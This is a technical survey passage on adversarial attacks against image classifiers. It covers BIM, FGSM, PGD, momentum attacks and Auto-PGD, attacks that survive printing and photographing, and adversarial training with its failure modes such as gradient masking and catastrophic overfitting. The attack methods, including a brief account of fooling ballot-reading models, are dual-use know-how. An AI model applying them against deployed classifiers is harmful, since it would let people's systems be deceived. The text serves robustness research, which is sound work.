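The attack never succeeds in the last row, where the step equals the budget. This case matters in practice because some later descriptions of BIM write ε for both quantities. The survey *Adversarial Examples* does so in its formula for the least-likely class method, and *One Noise to Rule Them All* (Ergezer, Duong and colleagues, 2024) does so for BIM itself. Taken literally, such a formula makes the first BIM step identical to FGSM, since clipping at ε leaves a step of exactly ε unchanged. After that, each component either stays at the edge or jumps back to its original value. Away from the limits of the pixel range, the total change to a component can then only be −ε, 0 or +ε, which prevents the fine adjustment that was the reason for iterating.

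In Ergezer and colleagues' experiments, BIM was mostly weaker than FGSM. On the 25 rendered images used to build the attacks, at the lowest noise level, average accuracy was 0.65 under BIM and 0.13 under FGSM, compared with 0.70 for unaltered images. One iteration of their formula would have matched FGSM exactly, so they must have used more iterations or a different step size. BIM could have been weaker because its steps repeatedly undid one another or were much smaller than the budget. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether iterating helps.

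Two papers on intrusion detection in vehicles use other conventions. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) writes ε for the step and applies the limit to the change between consecutive iterations, which would allow a total change of nε after n steps. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) sets α to ε divided by the number of steps, so a component changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

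### Results on 50,000 ImageNet images

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets ε from 2 to 128 brightness levels. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most probable label, and top-5 accuracy, which counts any answer with the true label among the five most probable. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budget, and accuracy stayed about the same up to ε = 32. It fell almost to zero by ε = 128, but that much noise also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. BIM was stronger than FGSM below ε = 48 and stopped improving beyond that.

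The companion paper *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives exact figures for the iterative attacks. It uses an Inception v3 model with 78.3% top-1 and 94.1% top-5 accuracy on unaltered images.

| Budget ε | BIM, top-1 | BIM, top-5 | Least-likely class, top-1 | Least-likely class, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 43.1% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 34.8% | 5.5% | 18.8% |
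| 8 | 26.4% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 28.8% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

FGSM's error of 63–69% corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of 31–37%, so at ε = 16 BIM, with 20 gradients, lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points more than FGSM did with one. The least-likely class method also used 20 gradients and left almost no images correctly classified. This is odd because BIM succeeds with any wrong label, while the least-likely class method targets the label that should be hardest to reach. Successful perturbations evidently existed within the budget for nearly all the images, but BIM failed to find them for about a quarter.

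One possible reason is that the classifier was so certain of the true label on those images that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, so a sign method could not change them. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found many images on which attacks such as FGSM failed and the loss was below 10⁻⁸. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues attacked a network trained to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones, and the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. The least-likely class method avoids the problem because the loss for a very improbable label is large.

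The top-5 figures fit this explanation. At ε = 16, BIM left the true label in first place for 25.9% of images and in second to fifth place for only 2.9%, so it almost always either pushed the label out of the top five or left it first. But nobody tested the explanation on Inception v3, and the label smoothing in that network's standard training counts against it. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the true label slightly below 1, which discourages the extreme certainty that would make the gradient vanish.

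### Printing and photographing the attacked images

Before 2016, researchers had fed adversarial images to neural networks as files. A robot or a phone app gets its images from a camera, so Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images would still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They printed pairs of original and attacked images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, in ordinary indoor light and with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. A program used codes in the four corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop out the individual images. If the program could not find all four codes, they discarded the whole photograph, which typically removed 3–6% of the images.

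Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested FGSM, BIM and the least-likely class method at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 102 images per condition. In the "average case" they chose the images at random. In the "prefiltered case" they chose images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, with a probability of at least 0.8 on its top label. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who checks on a computer that the attack works before printing anything.

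They measure survival by the destruction rate. This is the share of successfully attacked images, meaning those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, that it labels correctly again once they are printed and photographed. If an attack flips six images and the classifier labels three of the six photographs correctly, the destruction rate is 50%. A low rate favours the attacker. One weakness of the measure is that a photograph mislabelled because of blur or poor light counts as a surviving attack, even if the perturbation did not cause the error.

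The results at ε = 16, all for top-1 labels, were:

| | FGSM | BIM | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images: accuracy on attacked files | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Random images: accuracy on photographs of them | 36.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Random images: destruction rate | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| Prefiltered images: destruction rate | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Prefiltered images: accuracy on photographs of the originals | 81.8% | 93.3% | 95.8% |

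The least-likely class method was by far the strongest attack on image files but the weakest on photographs of the printed images, while FGSM went from weakest to strongest. Kurakin and colleagues did not try to adapt any of the attacks to printing.

A hundred images are enough to establish the reversal in the prefiltered case. The percentages are consistent with 5 of 99, 54 of 90 and 84 of 96 usable photographs, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2–11%, 50–70% and 79–93%. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because each photograph contained several images and one badly lit page could affect them all. The gap remains among images whose original was classified correctly from the photograph. For these, FGSM's destruction rate is at most 5 of 81 (6%) and BIM's is at least 48 of 84 (57%). The order is the same at all four budgets, in both the random and the prefiltered sets.

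The sample supports much weaker conclusions about how harmful each attack is to randomly chosen pictures. At ε = 16 the classifier correctly classified 36.4% of FGSM photographs and 49.0% of BIM photographs, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 26 points. At ε = 8 it classified 49.0% of FGSM photographs and 51.0% of BIM photographs correctly. At ε = 4 BIM was slightly more harmful, with 48.0% classified correctly against 52.9% for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues say that an attacker using FGSM at ε = 16 could expect about two-thirds of photographs to be misclassified, but not all of that error is due to the attack, because the classifier also misclassified 20% of the photographs of the unaltered images.

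They were surprised that prefiltering made the iterative attacks do worse. BIM's destruction rate rose from 40.4% on random images to 60.0% on images where it had succeeded with high confidence. They suggest that an iterative attack reaches high confidence through delicate adjustments that printing ruins. The choice of originals may also have contributed. The classifier correctly classified 93.3% of the photographs of BIM's prefiltered originals, against 72.9% for the random ones, so fewer errors caused by the camera alone counted as successes for the attack.

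### Why finer perturbations survive less well

FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full ε, in a pattern set by one gradient. BIM can reverse direction at individual pixels, so many values change by less than ε. Its pattern also depends on the exact brightness of the surrounding pixels. Printing and photographing an image changes those brightnesses and blurs neighbouring pixels together.

The one-variable example gives a simplified picture of the effect. Suppose printing shrinks every perturbation to 70% of its size. BIM's best point moves from x = 0.5 to 0.35, where the margin is 0.03, so the classifier is right again. FGSM's failed attempt moves from x = 1 to 0.7, where the margin is −0.09, so the attack now succeeds. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Photographing the randomly chosen FGSM images undid 12.5% of the successful attacks but did not change overall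 accuracy, so other images must have gone from correctly classified to misclassified.

To find out which part of the process undoes the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple transformations to 1,000 attacked images on a computer, at ε = 16. Changing brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of least-likely class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. This supports the explanation, because brightness and contrast changes alter all pixels in the same way and leave the pattern intact, whereas the other three transformations disturb fine detail. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that examples built to withstand random noise also survive other transformations better.

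The methods rank in the same order when the attack is transferred to another network. Of the images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 at ε = 16, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for the least-likely class method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the particular network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) found that, at the same budget, success against other networks gradually fell as the number of iterations rose from 1 to 10. Extra iterations fit the perturbation more closely to one exact function, and that function changes when the image is photographed or given to a second network.

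### Attacks that allow for the camera

If that is right, iterating should help again once the gradient accounts for the camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the photograph experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, using six images and a different network, ResNet-50, and compared FGSM with 12 steps of PGD. Ordinary attacks were again much weaker in photographs. At a budget of 8/255, both attacks fooled the network on all six digital files, but it classified three of the six photographs correctly under each attack.

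They then printed and photographed the image at every step, computed the loss on the photograph, and applied the resulting gradient to the file as if printing had changed nothing. This approximation is crude, but it suits a sign method because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. With this change, PGD caused every photograph to be misclassified at budgets of 4/255 and above, while FGSM needed 16/255. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, but the direction of the result agrees with the explanation.

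Printing every intermediate image is laborious, and the result is specific to one printer and camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, instead averaged the gradient over many simulated changes of angle, distance, lighting and colour. They applied the method to the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. A classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various angles and labelled it correctly in two. This was a much harder task than fooling a classifier with the flat prints of 2016, which, as Wiyatno and colleagues note, seem to work only when directly in front of the camera.

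Whether an attack survives printing and scanning also depends on the model under attack. Mahmood and colleagues used a stronger attack related to PGD to make empty ballot bubbles register as filled. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the altered digital images fooled all six models every time. Printing replaces shades of grey with patterns of black dots. After the images were printed and scanned, two convolutional networks read all 500 bubbles correctly, but a linear classifier still misread every one.

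Research on physical attacks has since turned mostly to printed patches and patterns covering whole objects, which do not require every pixel change to be small. *AdvScene* (2026) still treats changes of viewpoint, lighting and distance as a central difficulty. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that better camera simulation has largely solved this problem for patterns on 3D objects, and that the main remaining obstacle is transfer between models.

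## Networks trained on one-step attacks and broken by iterative ones

Training on one-step examples needs only one extra gradient per image, which makes it practical on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network this way on ImageNet in 2016. It lost little accuracy under one-step attacks, but iterative attacks fooled it about as easily as a network without this training. Later work traced the gap to the training, which lets a network lower its loss on FGSM examples by making FGSM a weaker attack, without becoming harder to fool by other means.

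### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 in batches of 32 images. They replaced half of each batch with attacked versions, which they made against the current weights using the least-likely class method with a single step of size ε. They drew this budget at random for each image, up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

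| Attack on the test images | ε | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely class | 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| One-step least-likely class | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training made the network almost fully robust to the one-step attack but slightly more vulnerable to BIM, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this did not make the network robust, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They were somewhat reassured that iterative examples transfer poorly, since an attacker without access to the network would have to rely on one-step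 attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

### Label leaking

Training and testing with FGSM itself gave results that looked even better. The network labelled 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8. The attack must therefore have turned wrong answers into right ones for at least 12.1% of the 50,000 validation images, or about 6,000.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. With a two-label linear classifier, for example, FGSM subtracts ε sign(w) from every image with a positive label and adds it to every image with a negative one. Each attacked image then contains one of two fixed patterns, and a network that recognises them can classify the image from the pattern alone. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image,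 but Kurakin and colleagues believe that one gradient step is still predictable enough for the network to learn. The effect disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

Their remedy is to keep the true label out of the attack. For testing, they recommend replacing the true label in the FGSM formula with the label the network predicts, or using a one-step attack towards another label. For training, they prefer a step towards the least likely label or a random one. When training and testing both used the least likely label, accuracy under attack was 72.0–73.4%, which was below the 77.3% on unaltered images, as expected.

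The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on MNIST in 2014 also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 examples at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because errors caused by the attack were far more common.

Leaked labels may not fully explain why accuracy on one-step adversarial images can exceed accuracy on clean ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports this effect even when the attack never used the true label. In networks trained on one-step examples, the gradient at the original image was slightly negatively correlated with the gradient a few brightness levels away. A step along the original gradient could therefore lower the loss and help the classifier without revealing the label.

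### Gradient masking

The ImageNet network in the table was trained with least-likely labels, so label leaking cannot explain why BIM still broke it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a different reason in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training is meant to minimise the largest loss within the budget, but one-step training minimises the loss only at the point the attack reaches. Training can make that loss small either by making the network robust throughout the budget or by distorting the loss surface so that the gradient at the image leads the attack to a harmless point. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

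Tramèr and colleagues found that the gradient of the adversarially trained Inception v3 was large but pointed in a direction of little use to the one-step attack. On a standard network, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface had not become flat at the images.

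A classifier with two input variables, u and v, shows how this works. Let its margin, which is positive when the label is right, be

m(u, v) = 0.9 − u + 0.1v − uv

and let the attacker start at u = v = 0 and change each variable by at most 1. The slope at the start is −1 in u and 0.1 in v, so the surface is nearly flat in the v direction. FGSM raises u to 1 and lowers v to −1, where the margin is 0.8 and the label is still right. But the slope in v is 0.1 − u. It changes sign as soon as u passes 0.1, and at u = 1 it is −0.9, nine times as steep as at the start and in the opposite direction. BIM with steps of 0.25 lowers v on its first step, raises it from the second step on, and flips the label on the third, at u = 0.75 and v = 0.25. After six steps it reaches u = v = 1, where the margin is −1.

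A transfer attack can find an adversarial example in one step. If another network has a margin that falls as u and v rise, FGSM on that network raises both variables to 1, and the resulting example also fools the masked classifier. A white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack must be missing perturbations, so comparing the two is a simple test for masking. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 had already failed this test.

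### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues also found a way to escape the misleading region without a second network. Their attack, R+FGSM, first moves every component by α in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and spends the rest of the budget on a sign step:

x′ = x + α sign(r), where r is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇L(x′, y))

It still needs only one gradient. In the two-variable example, with α = 0.5, two of the four possible random steps lead to a wrong label, while plain FGSM always fails. The next table gives top-1 error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256, with α = ε/2 and every attack aimed at the least likely label.

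| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The one-step white-box attack raised the trained network's error by less than five percentage points, the transferred attack by 14, and the attack with a random first step by 43. On this network, a random step followed by a gradient step caused more errors than two gradient steps, so the first gradient was a worse direction than a random one. On a second network, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were more effective, causing an error of 41.6% compared with 37.5% for the random version.

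The transfer figures also showed that such networks were vulnerable to attackers without access to them. In response, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks, so that the network in training could not weaken those examples by changing its own weights. This ensemble adversarial training lowered Inception v3's worst error across 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but error rates under white-box iterative attacks stayed about the same.

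Training on R+FGSM examples did not make networks robust to iterative attacks either. An MNIST network trained this way labelled over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

### Collapse within an epoch

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack on this network as PGD, and the loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

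They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. After that drop, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the rest of the permitted region.

In the one-variable margin used earlier to compare step sizes, errors occur only between the original input and the full FGSM step, which is the pattern that collapse produces. FGSM training computes the loss only at the full step, where the label is right, so it misses the errors in between. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) confirms the pattern in real networks, where shorter FGSM perturbations fooled the network more often than full-length ones after collapse. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call this epsilon overfitting. Their collapsed network,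 trained at 8/255, had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues had avoided a fixed budget for much the same reason ten years earlier.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

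Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation closer to label leaking. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain patterns shared by all images of a class, and that the network learns to respond to these patterns as it would to a trigger planted by an attacker. One of their collapsed networks had 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. When they added a training objective term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class, the network did not collapse and had 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD. The added term may also have made the loss surface smoother, so the experiment does not show whether shared patterns or curvature caused the collapse.

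### Random starts and step size

Wong and colleagues found that a small change to FGSM training prevented the collapse at 8/255. They started each perturbation at a random point anywhere within the budget, took one sign step of size α, and clipped the result to the budget. R+FGSM instead starts at a fixed distance from the image and takes a shorter step. Over ten runs on MNIST at ε = 0.3, networks trained with R+FGSM averaged 34.58% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Those trained with the new version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

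The step size still mattered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived a formula for the typical (root-mean-square) change to a component after a random start, a step of α and clipping:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

Putting the step sizes from Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments into it gives the third column below.

| Starting point | Step size α | Typical change per component | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
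|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Both runs that collapsed perturbed every component by the full ε. With a step size of α = 2ε, the sign step always moves a component to the edge of the allowed range, wherever it started, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

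Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by showing the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every component of the perturbation set to −ε or +ε, as in FGSM. The network did not collapse, and its accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was unnecessary when the attack used several gradients. They then removed the randomness from FGSM training and shortened the step to 7/255. Accuracy at the best point in each run was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. They argue that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation, and the gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance.

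Adding a random start with α = 1.25ε raised the largest perturbation budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Successful FGSM training does make networks robust. Using an exact verification method on small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 causes a misclassification for 96.8% of test images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

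### Remedies for the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training once the network starts losing its robustness to iterative attacks. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped when accuracy under the attack dropped. With this check, the network trained on one-step attacks that started at the original image reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

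Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, called GradAlign, for low gradient alignment. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255. Training took about three times as long because the penalty requires differentiating the gradient.

SORA gets similar information with almost no extra computation, because training already computes one gradient to build the attack and another to update the weights on the attacked image. Teymourian and colleagues compare the two through the ratio v = p·g′/‖g‖₁, where g is the first gradient, p its signs and g′ the second gradient. The ratio is 1 if the loss is linear along the step, and it falls as the surface bends and the slope decreases. The maximum step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε, so a low v makes it smaller. Each component then takes a random step between zero and that maximum. At a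 budget ε of 8/255, the cap applies when v is above about 0.68, and a v of 0 gives a maximum of about 5/255.

Adjusting the step size made little difference on CIFAR-10, where SORA used the largest step almost throughout training. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, SORA kept changing the step and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Plain FGSM training reached 0.42%, and N-FGSM, which adds larger random noise before the step, reached 1.90%. SORA used the same settings for every data set, which is a stricter test than tuning them for each one.

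Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why a network that has lost the robustness it had an epoch earlier does not regain it. Pan repeated plain FGSM training and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The loss is thus nearly flat in the weights along the path to collapse, although it is sharply curved in the input, so training has almost no gradient to push the weights back.

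One remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four collapsed with them, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a common comparison of fast training methods, reports scores of 37.28% for plain FGSM training and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights.

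Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The outcome also depends on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the average had deteriorated too, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Resets cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights. The rule never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so the good results there are due to the underlying training method.

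Starting from a pre-trained network may avoid the problem in some settings. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM training from scratch on the Caltech256 photographs collapsed at ε = 8, but fine-tuning only the bias terms of a pre-trained network stayed stable for ε below 24. The two networks had different architectures, so pre-training may not be the only reason for the difference.

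Pan's run also shows that adding a few steps to FGSM does not make it a reliable test. As the network collapsed, its accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, close to the FGSM figure, while ten-step PGD revealed the failure. Three steps can move each component at most 6/255 from its starting value and give the attack little chance to change direction.

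## Projected gradient descent, AutoAttack and public robustness rankings

As Pan's run shows, anyone who tests a defence needs to know whether the attack was strong enough. To address this, researchers began reporting results against stronger attacks than FGSM and BIM. From 2017 they used PGD with many steps and several starting points, and from 2020 they used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the best-known public ranking of robust classifiers uses for its tests.

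### Attack and defence as one problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(h(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation over the weights θ is adversarial training. FGSM and BIM are both approximate ways to find the maximum. PGD is another, with the update

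xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α sign(∇L(xₙ, y)))

where Π moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. This operation is called projection. Under a max-norm limit, the nearest point comes from clipping each component separately, so the update is the same as BIM's. Other norms give other projections. With a limit of 0.5, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.5) under the max norm, but (0.3, 0.4) under the Euclidean norm, which shrinks the whole vector to length 0.5.

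For max-norm attacks, PGD adds to BIM a random starting point within the budget and the option to restart from new random points. An image then counts as robust only if every run fails. In the one-variable example from the discussion of BIM, steps as large as the budget jumped back and forth over the region of errors forever. A start drawn uniformly from the permitted range lands in that region about one time in five, so at least one of ten starts would land there with a probability of about 90%.

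Readers can't tell from the name PGD alone which version of the attack a paper used. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) starts PGD at the original image, which makes it BIM with more steps. Carlini and colleagues consider PGD and BIM so similar that running both adds little to an evaluation.

To test whether PGD comes close to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per data set. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. Agreement among many runs of one method is limited evidence for this, and they concede that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

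### One network under weaker and stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues then trained networks on PGD examples, using 40 steps per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of each trained network when the attacker knows its weights.

| Data, budget and step size | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
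| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

(The step sizes apply only to PGD.)

On MNIST, FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and the strongest attack lowered it by 9.5, so reporting only FGSM would have left out two-thirds of the drop. On CIFAR-10, the network had trained on the seven-step attack, and a 20-step attack lowered accuracy by 4.2 points more than the seven-step one.

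These networks pass the transfer test that the 2014 network failed. Seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the white-box attack. The training also needed large networks. Small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered digits. Kurakin and colleagues had already suspected that limited network size was why iterative training failed on ImageNet.

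### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

An attack that takes n steps of size α from the original image can reach the edge of the budget only if nα is at least ε. If it starts at a random point, nα must be at least 2ε to guarantee that it can cross the whole permitted range. The steps of the seven-step CIFAR-10 attack add up to 14 brightness levels, less than the range of 16, whereas those of the 20-step attack add up to 40, which leaves room for changes of direction. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a common setting of 20 steps of ε/4 with three random starts, so each run can cross the range two and a half times.

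The loss should also level off over the iterations. In Durgule's tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it did so before the 20th step. However, the loss can level off below its maximum. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value that a better attack reached.

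One cause is that fixed steps can repeatedly overshoot a maximum. Suppose the loss depends on two variables and peaks at u = 2, v = 0.1, while the budget limits both to 1. With steps of 0.25 from the origin, PGD reaches the edge u = 1 after four steps and stays there, but v alternates between 0 and 0.25 because each step overshoots 0.1. If the label flips only when u = 1 and v is within 0.05 of 0.1, this attack never succeeds. Halving the step lets v reach 0.125, and the label flips.

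Doldo and colleagues found such cycles in real networks. Each PGD step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point must repeat the same path, and the attacker can stop there without changing the result. On a robust ImageNet network called ConvNeXt-L, stopping each run at its first repeat or first success cut the total from 29.1 million iterations to 2.7 million, with accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. For images that the attack couldn't fool, the median run stopped after 82 iterations, so most of a 1,000-step PGD run on a typical robust image just repeats earlier steps. On two of the 12 networks, though, most of the unsuccessful runs hadn't repeated even after 1,000 steps. Successful attacks usually needed only two or three steps.

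### Momentum and Auto-PGD

Momentum gives the attack a memory. The momentum iterative method (MIM), which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced, keeps a running total of gradients and steps along its sign:

gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇L(xₙ, y)/‖∇L(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α sign(gₙ₊₁)}

The factor μ sets how much of the previous total MIM keeps at each step, and a value of 1 keeps all of it. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is 0.03, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.01 over four steps, BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to its starting value. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, so MIM moves the pixel up every time.

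Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD combines momentum with automatic step-size adjustment, and the user chooses only the number of iterations. The initial step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted range at once. Each move is 75% of the newly proposed step plus 25% of the previous move. In a run of 100 iterations, the attack checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the smaller later steps search around the best point.

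Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD on 43 networks with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where the largest step size, 2ε, worked best.

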